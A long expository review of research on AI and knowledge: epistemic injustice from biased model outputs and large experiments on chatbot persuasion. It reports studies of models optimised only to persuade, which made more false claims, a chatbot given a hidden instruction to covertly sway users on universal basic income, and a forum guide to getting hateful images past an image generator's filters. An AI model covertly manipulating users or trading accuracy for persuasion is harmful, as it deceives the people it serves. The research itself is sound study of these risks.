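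A warning about bias is an undercutting defeater, which means it gives a reason to stop trusting the grounds for a belief but isn't evidence that the belief is false. In principle, it should return Leonard's confidence from 0.97 to 0.50. People writing an essay, however, can judge many of the suggestions for themselves. One suggestion in the study argued that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. The quality of that argument doesn't depend on whether the assistant is biased, so a warned writer who finds it convincing isn't necessarily making a mistake.

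The warning should weaken the impression that there is little to say for the other side. But it does not tell people what the other side's arguments are, and someone who has just spent several minutes writing the case against the death penalty may find it hard to think of any. This may be why the warnings failed, although the experiment could have missed a small reduction.

Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better next to each suggestion. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help. None of these experiments tried the more direct remedy of showing people the arguments the assistant had left out.

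## How biased outputs wrong people as sources of knowledge

A biased answer can mislead its reader. It can also wrong people who never use the system, by making others less willing to believe them or less able to understand what they describe. Philosophers discuss these wrongs mostly in terms that Miranda Fricker introduced. They disagree about whether a machine can commit such wrongs.

### Disbelief and missing words

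Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice makes a hearer give someone's word less credit than it deserves. *Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) takes an example from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The fiancé's father replies, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts," and Ripley escapes justice.

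Pettigrew (2023) gives a smaller, numerical example in *What is the characteristic wrong of testimonial injustice?* Cal, a visitor to Glasgow, doesn't know whether the station is to his left or right. Elspeth, who lives there, tells him it is to the right. His evidence supports a credence of 0.85 that it is, but he thinks women are bad at directions and raises his credence only to 0.70. Since he began at even odds, he has treated her testimony as having a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, when he should have used 5.7. It is puzzling that Elspeth is the one wronged, since she still knows where the station is and Cal may get lost.

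Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make an important experience understood because their group has had too little part in shaping shared concepts. Clanchy (2023) retells Fricker's main example, the story of Carmita Wood, in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*. Wood quit her job at Cornell University in 1974 because a professor kept touching her. When the unemployment office asked why she had left, she could say only that her reasons were "personal", and it rejected her claim. The next year she sought help from a women's group whose members had all experienced something similar. They needed a name for it to advertise a public meeting and chose "sexual harassment". Clanchy suggests that Wood understood what the professor had done but had no way to make the official understand it.

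### Discredited witnesses

Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, divide each of Fricker's forms of epistemic injustice in two. In amplified testimonial injustice, a model repeats prejudices from its training text to a huge audience, many of whom consider it objective. Their main evidence comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In January 2023 NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to write up 100 false stories, and it wrote 80. Two months later GPT-4 wrote all 100. One of the stories was that the parents of children killed in the 2018 Parkland school shooting were "crisis actors" whom the government had hired to promote gun control.

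That story wrongs the parents and the eyewitnesses. Anyone who believes it will expect them to say the same things whether or not they are telling the truth, so their testimony will no longer count as evidence either way. Kay and colleagues point out that for this to happen, readers must trust the model too much as well as trusting the witnesses too little.

However, NewsGuard asked the models for falsehoods, so it measured how readily they complied rather than what they told people who asked sincere questions. Both models are also long out of date. The conspiracy theorists attacked the Parkland parents for their politics, whereas Fricker's central cases involve prejudice against a social identity such as race or gender.

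In a better example from Kay and colleagues, ChatGPT was asked to write from the Chinese Communist Party's point of view and described the camps holding Uyghurs as "vocational education and training centers". This propaganda was also requested, but the training experiment by Waight and colleagues suggests that a request isn't necessary, because government-scripted articles in the training text can shift a model's ordinary answers. A reader who sees the official description of the camps in an ordinary answer has a reason to doubt former detainees. Kay and colleagues infer that trust in such groups then declines, but they do not measure it.

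In manipulative testimonial injustice, people deliberately use an AI system to discredit others. After Microsoft released its Bing Image Creator, a guide to getting white supremacist memes past the safety filters circulated on the forum 4chan. Researchers at Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, reproduced the abuse and obtained antisemitic, Islamophobic and racist propaganda. Kay and colleagues describe a gradual harm, in which such images feed prejudice against a group and prejudiced people then discount what its members say. This can happen even though few viewers would mistake a meme for a report of fact.

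People can also exploit the existence of AI fakes by dismissing real footage as fake. A candidate for the US Congress claimed that the video of police murdering George Floyd was a deepfake. Once everyone knows that software can fabricate footage, real footage becomes weaker evidence. This probably does the most harm to people who need video evidence because officials won't take their word.

### Missing cultures and unequal answers

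Kay and colleagues use "hermeneutical ignorance" for cases where a model misrepresents people because it lacks the cultural understanding to portray them properly. Their example is a set of group selfies by an imaginary time traveller, made with the image generator Midjourney. Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors beam at the camera like modern Americans, and Spanish conquistadors grin beside Aztec warriors. Viewers may conclude that people everywhere have always shown friendliness in this way, or that the conquest was friendly. Others may also misread living people as cold if they come from cultures where people smile less at strangers.

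Kay and colleagues attribute such mistakes to inherent limits of the technology, since models have no bodies or upbringing. That seems too pessimistic about this example. A developer could collect more varied photographs, and a user could ask for solemn faces.

Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, argues for a broader harm, "generative hermeneutical erasure". According to *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), the worry is that AI systems present one way of making sense of life as a "view from nowhere" and so wear away non-Western ones. The evidence comes from models' answers to questions such as "What gives life to the body?" and "How does fatherhood shape children?" Wood had no word for her experience, whereas non-Western communities already have the concepts that the answers leave out. But the answers can show only what a model omits. It would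 take years of observation to learn whether people who read them stop using their own concepts.

Access injustice occurs when people get worse information because of who they are. In one study of speech recognition, African American users had trouble controlling voice-activated devices unless they changed how they spoke. With chatbots, the difference often depends on language. Kay and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Kazenwadel and Steinert asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. The average death toll in its answers about a Turkish strike on alleged Kurdish militants was lower when the question was in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. Its figures for Israeli strikes were also lower when the question was in Hebrew than in Arabic, and its Hebrew answers were more likely to deny that one of the strikes had happened.

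If the higher figures are correct, the model gives people who ask in Turkish or Hebrew numbers that are too low. This differs from the usual worry about access, which is that speakers of neglected languages get worse answers. The survivors still suffer an injustice, because Turkish and Hebrew readers will think the survivors' accounts are exaggerated.

Newer models have not closed the gap between languages, since Messing still found in 2026 that it was linked to press freedom. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) traces hermeneutical injustice to a mismatch between a community's vigorous use of its language and that language's small presence online. Uyghur has both problems, since little Uyghur text is on the web and a sizeable share of it comes from state media.

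These differences are also hard to notice. In *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, Milano and Prunkl (2025) argue that profiling can deprive people of what they need to interpret their experiences, and so make injustice harder to discover. Wood's group found a name for sexual harassment by comparing stories, but two people who ask a chatbot about the same airstrike in different languages will probably never compare its answers.

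### Injustice without a prejudiced hearer

A sceptic could accept all these cases and still deny that the systems commit any injustice, because a model holds no prejudice and, on most views, does not hear testimony as a juror does. The sceptic would treat the outputs as errors to be corrected.

Fricker's own account partly supports the sceptic. In one of her examples, an ethicist works in a medical department. A philosopher looks him up online, mistakes him for a medic, and therefore gives little weight to his views on ethics. Fricker calls this an innocent error and says it does the ethicist no testimonial injustice. She thinks there would be no testimonial injustice even if the search had been hopelessly careless, because the "ethical poison" has to come from prejudice. Someone who believes a chatbot's mistake about another person seems very similar to the careless searcher.

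One reply is that a human hearer is usually involved. BMJ's *How much credibility does my testimony deserve* (2023) discusses software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. A doctor may believe the score over the patient, even though the score can rest on a spurious correlation, particularly for disadvantaged patients. This is a serious wrong on any ordinary view, but the doctor's mistake may be too much trust in machines rather than prejudice against the patient, in which case Fricker's definition would still exclude it.

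A definition of testimonial injustice that excludes AI models because they can't be blamed may be too narrow. Human prejudice often works without conscious thought, and *Testimonial Injustice and the Puzzle of Hearer Culpability* (2025) argues that a speaker can suffer testimonial injustice even when the hearer seems blameless. If blameless people can commit it, the fact that nobody can blame a model is little reason to think a model can't.

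Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, suggest that a system's "belief-like states" could themselves wrong someone. They discuss COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It gave Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, a risk score of 8, and Vernon Prater, a white man with two armed robberies and an attempted one, a score of 3. One author finds it intuitive that the score in itself wronged Borden, but the other does not find this intuitive if nobody ever saw the score or acted on it. This disagreement makes the argument unlikely to persuade sceptics.

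In *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice*, Perrine proposes that people suffer testimonial injustice when something interferes in an important way with their capacity to give knowledge, which includes their capacity to acquire it. This account doesn't require prejudice, since people can be harmed without ill will. A doctor can unknowingly give a patient a drug they are allergic to, and a company that dumps a legal quantity of chemicals can make its neighbours infertile. On this account, a voice system that can't understand someone's dialect could cause testimonial injustice, as could a chatbot that keeps a language community ignorant.

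But Perrine also holds that disbelief alone does not interfere with this capacity, since a person can know something and say it clearly even if the audience ignores them. The Parkland parents would therefore suffer testimonial injustice only if the lies led them to stop speaking or to doubt themselves. His examples also establish less than he needs, because they show that people can be harmed without ill will, and not every harm wrongs someone.

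The most promising reply locates the wrong in institutions and their effects. Fricker accepts that social power can operate without anyone exercising it, as when members of a group don't vote because they have learned to think that politics is not for people like them. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, points out that hermeneutical injustice works this way too. No individual kept the phrase "sexual harassment" from Wood. He compares technology to road underpasses built so low that they prevented some citizens from reaching a public beach they were entitled to use, even though underpasses have no intentions. Miragoli, in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, likewise looks for the structural roots of AI-based injustice rather than for particular harmful systems.

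One workable way to tell injustice from inaccuracy is to ask whether an error results from how an institution treated the people affected. A chatbot that gets train times wrong for everybody is merely inaccurate. If it gets them wrong mainly in Kurmanji, because its developer could have supported the language but decided that its speakers mattered less, those speakers have a complaint against the developer that correcting one timetable would not resolve. This test works well for hermeneutical ignorance and access injustice, but less well for a single false statement about one person, which may be defamatory without being part of any pattern.

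It also requires a view about what people are entitled to. When Klenk argues that recommendation systems commit injustice, he explicitly assumes that people are entitled to truth. Few people would say that a developer owes every language community equally good answers at any cost, but how much it does owe them is a question about justice in general, which Fricker's concepts don't settle.

### When the averages look fine

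Kay and colleagues begin with Flint, Michigan, where officials dismissed residents' complaints about foul water that turned out to contain lead. Suppose a city uses a language model to decide which of 1,000 complaints about tap water need an inspection. The model is right about 98% of the 900 complaints in standard English, but only 68% of the 100 from a neighbourhood whose dialect it handles badly. In total it gets 950 right, so the city can truthfully report 95% accuracy. If most of the errors are genuine complaints that the model marked as not needing an inspection, officials will conclude that the neighbourhood's water is fine, even if they have no prejudice against the people who live there.

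Requiring equal error rates is the obvious remedy, but it may not be enough, as a variation on Pettigrew's example suggests. Suppose that when a stranger gives Cal directions, his evidence is too messy to call for one exact level of confidence in them, and permits anything from 80% to 90%. He always settles on 81% for women and 89% for men. Both are permissible, yet Pettigrew thinks Cal wrongs the women. Building on work by Rachel Fraser, Pettigrew attributes the wrong to unequal relations, because the prejudice that guides Cal helps keep women in an inferior position.

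Now suppose the city's model scores each complaint for believability, and the city inspects anything above 80. If the model gives women's complaints 81 and men's otherwise identical complaints 89, it makes the same decisions about both, so the error rates are equal. But if inspectors start with the highest scores, the women wait longer, and an official who reads the scores learns to take women's reports a little less seriously. Pettigrew's Cal is still a prejudiced person, so applying Pettigrew's account to software extends it. That seems reasonable if the model learned the gap from people who shared Cal's assumption. The city could detect the gap by checking how often each group's complaints turned out to be true, if it kept records.

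Repeated decisions create a different problem. In *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026) consider a professional network like LinkedIn that promotes deserving posts by men and women at the same rate. Promotion brings attention, and attention affects which posts the network promotes next. If ten men and ten women each write ten deserving posts, and the network promotes half of each group's, it could promote five by every writer, or all ten by five of the men and five of the women. Both feeds pass the test of equal treatment between the sexes, but the second promotes nothing by the other ten writers.

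Quaresmini and colleagues propose to detect this with measures that economists use for inequality, such as the Gini index:

$$G = \frac{\text{average gap between two writers' promotions}}{2 \times \text{average promotions per writer}}$$

The average gap covers every pairing of writers, including each writer with themselves. In the first feed there are no gaps, so the index is 0. In the second, half the pairings put a writer with ten promotions beside one with none, so the average gap is 5. Dividing that by twice the average number of promotions, which is also 5, gives an index of 5/10, or 0.5. The index does not show why ten writers received no promotions, and Quaresmini and colleagues count such a deficit as an injustice only when it is systematic and structured by prejudice against an identity.

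Fricker would object to treating credibility as something to share out evenly, because hearers should match it to the evidence. A court that believed every witness equally would get a perfect score of 0 on Quaresmini and colleagues' index, even though it would be doing its job very badly. The researchers can answer that attention, unlike belief, is scarce, so giving one writer undeserved prominence takes readers away from another. Their index is therefore better suited to measuring attention than credibility.

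## How conversation with an AI changes minds

Slanted summaries and writing assistants shift opinions without openly arguing for anything. A chatbot can also argue for one side and answer each objection as the person raises it. The largest studies of AI persuasion test this kind of conversation, using versions of the same experiment.

### The standard experiment

Participants rate a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that argues for it, and researchers compare their final ratings with a control group's. If both groups start at an average of 50, but the persuaded group ends at 62 and the control group at 51, the persuasive effect is 11 points.

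This design can show that the conversation caused the shift, but not that people would have had the conversation outside the study, where nobody pays them to stay and other things compete for their attention. The study also has nobody arguing the other side. Some participants may change their rating to please the researchers, though that would not easily explain effects that last for months.

Conversation with an AI can lead people to act, although a changed rating may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In the second experiment, talking to the AI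 raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

The strategies that changed people's ratings of a petition most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Across eight strategies, the correlation between the two effects was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing ratings but the worst for getting signatures. It still increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the correlation was only 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment.

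The two measures may capture effects on different people. Ratings changed mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. An experiment that measures only ratings can therefore miss an AI system's ability to get supporters to act.

### AI against expert persuaders

Members of the public make weak opponents for an AI system, so Hackenburg and colleagues also recruited people with a record of persuading others. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The first three experiments concerned UK policies and gave these results, in points on the 100-point scale:

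| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | Their effect | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None required | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | Top performers among 1,154 people in a four-round contest | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
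| 56 elite debaters | Semifinalists or better at major competitions; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies they expected to argue best. Every group except the members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, no individual persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

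The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Coaching led the debaters to write longer messages and make about 50% more claims, but it did not reliably make them more persuasive, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues then had the AI wait about 92 seconds before replying and adjusted its instructions until its messages were about as long as a debater's. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

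The restriction changed both the speed and the length of the messages, so it does not show which mattered. Hackenburg and colleagues think the explanation is the number of factual claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect and was a better predictor than the number of words. This is a correlation, since the experiment did not vary the number of claims while keeping everything else the same.

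The rules also favored the AI. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and they were talking to strangers. A friend, or a canvasser speaking on a doorstep, might be more persuasive.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. One conversation with the AI had a small lasting effect, but someone who uses a chatbot every week may have many such conversations.

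### Asking for money

The fourth experiment measured donations of real money. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for the same charity. Each participant received a £1 bonus after the conversation and could donate any part of it.

People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The 14.7 pence difference (11.3 to 18.1) arose partly because more people donated after talking to the AI, and partly because those who donated gave larger amounts.

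The model was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve. Facts about an action may therefore help persuade people to take it, even though facts about the issue were the least effective way to get petitions signed. However, people may give away a bonus they have just received more readily than their own savings. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

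### What makes a model more persuasive

The competition with human experts used only the strategy that an earlier project had identified as the best for changing attitudes, which was to give people a lot of information. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. They varied the models' size, training and instructions, and the information the models had about each participant.

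In one study, a 200-word message written by GPT-4o shifted readers' views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted people's views by 2.9 points more. About 40% of the conversation's effect remained after a month.

Larger models were modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasiveness (1.1 to 2.1). Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, could matter more. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

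Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. In one method, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. Another method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the participant's view. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

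The table compares these changes with the effect of simply telling a model to use facts and evidence.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, on open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, on open models | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.3 over "be as persuasive as you can" | −16 for the newer GPT-4o, compared with its other instructions |

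The reward model made Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added much less to commercial models, about 0.6 points on average. A campaign with little money could therefore build a model about as persuasive as a leading company's model from the previous year, without the company's safeguards.

Telling the model about the participant added only 0.4 points (0.2 to 0.6), whether the model learned just the person's initial opinion and reasons or also details such as age and party. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that most scholars believe in the power of microtargeting, or tailoring messages to a person or group, although critics doubt that different groups respond very differently to the same message. The small effect supports the critics. But a model can adapt to what people tell it in conversation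 even without a profile, so the experiment measured only the effect of the extra information.

The model was more persuasive when told to use facts than when told to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values. Telling it to make moral appeals worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Across the sets of instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Across all the conditions in the project, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

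When models made more claims, more of them were often false. A model with web access rated 81% of all the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that needs enough facts will "run out of good ones" and use worse ones.

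This would make the falsehoods a by-product of the method rather than the reason it works, and the evidence mostly supports this. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that a larger number of inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive, after accounting for the total number of claims. Telling one model to invent information also did not make it significantly more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

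A model can be more persuasive without being less accurate. Among open models with the same post-training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. In the later competition with human experts, some AI models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

The danger is greatest when someone optimises an AI only for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and people who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. This AI would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition, which works out to about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

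### Three elections

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than opinions about a famous politician. A study in *Nature*, also from December 2025, tested this in three national elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes the American experiment, which took place about two months before the 2024 presidential election. Models arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and models arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The larger effect was about four times that of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

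In one study, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that they knew would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that about a third of the AI's persuasive effect remained a month later.

The effects were much larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where models moved the other side's voters by about 10 points. In News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, Rand says that roughly one person in ten in those countries reported changing their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States. The most likely reason is that most Americans had already heard a lot about Trump. When the researchers asked voters in Massachusetts about legalising psychedelic drugs, which fewer people have fixed views on,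 the effects exceeded 10 points.

Shifting towards a candidate is also far from voting for them. The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News that the American conversations made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate. A shift of a few points could still matter in a close election if a campaign got enough voters to talk to its chatbot.

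Persuasion depended heavily on facts here as well. Models were more persuasive when they discussed policies than when they discussed personalities, and became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. The models had instructions to be truthful and most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasive AI can exploit gaps in what a model knows. If so, models with the same instruction to be truthful could mislead one side's audience more than the other's.

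### Why earlier studies found a tie

Before these results, the evidence that AI could out-argue people was weak. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared AI with human persuaders. The average difference in persuasiveness was negligible, at 0.02 standard deviations. But results varied between studies, and chance could not explain about three-quarters of that variation.

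The 12 comparisons used older models. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and none used a model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation, and most of those messages were under 200 words. If AI's main advantage is that it can write more, keeping messages short removes that advantage, much as slowing the AI down removed its lead over the debaters. Hölbling and colleagues could not confirm that any one factor explained the disagreement, but they had only 12 comparisons.

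The human side of the comparison varied too. Nearly half the participants came from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which found no evidence that a chatbot persuaded people better than human campaign material. In one of its experiments, the chatbot was compared with a professionally made campaign advertisement lasting 30 to 60 seconds. An advertisement that persuades as well as a conversation in a fraction of the time may be the better choice for a campaign, even if the chatbot would beat any human in a text debate.

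*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The result for customising is close to that of the project with 76,977 participants, which found a gain of half a point that a smaller experiment could easily miss. The findings on conversation conflict, and the larger project deserves more weight because it found a gain of about 3 points with two different models.

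### Evidence or sheer volume

A model that changes minds by supplying facts may seem to persuade rationally, since it offers reasons that people can inspect. There is also good evidence that people respond to what it tells them. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, about twice as much as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them.

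People who change their minds after talking with an AI seem to be doing more than deferring to a machine. Waldron mentions an experiment in which a chatbot's arguments made people less convinced of conspiracy theories, including people who thought the chatbot was a human expert. People can also discount a source they distrust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot arguing for the consensus of academic economists was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. Manipulative tactics explain little of the change in belief, at least in everyday advice. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) found that the tactics an automated detector identified in 1,035 conversations did not correspond to how much people's beliefs changed.

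Hackenburg and colleagues connect their results to a "quasi-Bayesian" account of persuasion, on which people move towards new information and move further when they knew less to begin with. The size of the shifts suggests that people are also fairly cautious. Suppose that each of the AI's 37 claims had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 and that the claims were independent:

$$1.1^{37} \approx 34$$

Someone who started at even odds and took every claim at face value would end with a credence of 0.97. The participants' agreement with the policy moved by about 14 points. Going from 0.50 to 0.64 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, a likelihood ratio of less than 1.02 per claim. The comparison is rough because agreement with a policy is not a credence, but people seem to heavily discount what a one-sided persuader tells them.

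One argument against calling this rational persuasion is that the claims come too fast to check. A 294-word reply takes over a minute to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. A 14-minute conversation with 37 claims averages one every 23 seconds, and the participant also has to write replies in that time. Spending two minutes checking each claim would take about an hour and a quarter. Participants could in principle inspect the reasons they are given, but nobody would do so during the conversation and few would afterwards.

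The participants could not sense which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were equally associated with participants feeling that they had learned a lot, and about equally with a change of mind.

These findings show that reasoning well gives little protection against a persuader that gets its facts wrong. A false statistic can look as plausible as a true one, and someone who can't check either has no reason to treat them differently, so the findings don't prove that the participants reasoned badly. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the accuracy of AI persuasion then depends mostly on the people who build and deploy the model.

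Accurate facts can also mislead, for the same reason that Leonard's five findings about the blood test did. Models moved Harris voters towards Trump and Trump voters towards Harris, so a model's ability to produce a long list of points for one candidate is almost no evidence of which is better. It can still be reasonable to be moved by what is on the list. A Harris voter who had never heard a good argument for Trump's policies might sensibly become a little less sure after hearing one.

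The experiments cannot show why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little evidence, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the argument that a particular person finds convincing. In either case, people could be responding to reasons. But they may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. This is a fair rule of thumb with a human opponent, who has to work for every fact, but a poor one with a model that can produce dozens in seconds. One way to test this would be to pad a good argument with trivial facts, which should make it little more persuasive unless people are judging by the number of claims.

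Volume explains only part of the effect, though. When the AI was slowed down to about 12 claims per conversation, in messages of around 50 words, it still moved people by nearly 10 points, about 70% of what it achieved at full speed. At that pace, people had time to think about each point, even if they could not look it up.

Philosophers who judge manipulation by its effect on the listener would object mainly to conversations that left people with false beliefs or a false impression of the balance of evidence. Klenk instead looks at how the influencer chose the means of influence. The reward model picked each reply because it predicted that the reply would change the participant's mind, regardless of whether its claims were true. By Klenk's standard, the chatbot manipulated people even when everything it told them was true and relevant.

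## Why the effects shrink in ordinary use

In almost all of these experiments, researchers paid people to hear the AI out. Outside a study, people first have to come across the argument, and any change it makes has to last until it matters, for example until polling day. As a rough formula:

$$\text{average change} = \text{share reached} \times \text{change in those reached} \times \text{share of the change that lasts}$$

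Most persuasion experiments measure only how far a conversation moves the people who have it, because everyone in the persuasion group has the conversation and usually rates their opinion again straight afterwards. If an AI moves people by 10 points but reaches only one person in ten, and 40% of the change remains a month later, average opinion in the population has moved by 0.4 points.

Ordinary use could also make an AI more persuasive than it is in a study. People may trust a chatbot they know well, and it can return to a subject week after week.

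### Eight weeks of arguing in passing

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both possibilities. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants who already used an AI could bring a document describing their preferences. For four weeks, participants used the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, and their trust in it rose slightly.

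Velez and colleagues then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for eight weeks. In the covert group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income (UBI), which is regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. A control group used the chatbot without that instruction. The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

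The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money and automation. The hidden instruction let the chatbot mention UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations on any subject.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
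|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude to UBI, in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (about 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in support for paying $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median length of the sentences naming UBI, per conversation in which it came up | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in the feeling that the AI was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

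The evidence that the covert chatbot had any effect barely passes the researchers' test, and seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect. It is much clearer that any effect was small, since even the top of the interval, 0.069, is about a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation.

Weak models probably don't explain the smaller effects in ordinary use. When Velez and colleagues paid a separate group to discuss universal basic income with the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, the models moved opinions by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations, respectively.

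### Too few mentions, and too slight

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and began suggesting financial topics to talk about. They made these changes in all three groups to keep the comparison fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. Without the changes, reaching that share would have taken about 11 more weeks.

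The other 40% used what was for them an ordinary chatbot, so it is reasonable to assume that the hidden instruction did not affect them. The whole effect then comes from the people who met the topic:

$$\frac{0.034}{0.60} \approx 0.057$$

The chatbot hedged in some of the mentions, especially when it was supposed to argue against UBI and began by conceding its benefits. Velez and colleagues therefore also made a stricter estimate, counting only people to whom the chatbot argued its assigned side. That estimate is 0.068, with an interval from 0 to 0.136.

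Limited reach explains only a small part of the gap. If everyone had encountered the topic, the effect might have risen from 0.034 to 0.057, still about a sixth of 0.36.

The amount of text may not explain the rest either. People who encountered UBI did so in nearly four conversations on average, with around 54 words about it in each. They would have read about 200 words on it over the eight weeks, roughly as many as in the overt conversation. But they read them a sentence or two at a time, while trying to do something else. Someone asking for help with a household budget has little reason to think about a passing remark on social policy, and the chatbot could not answer objections that nobody raised.

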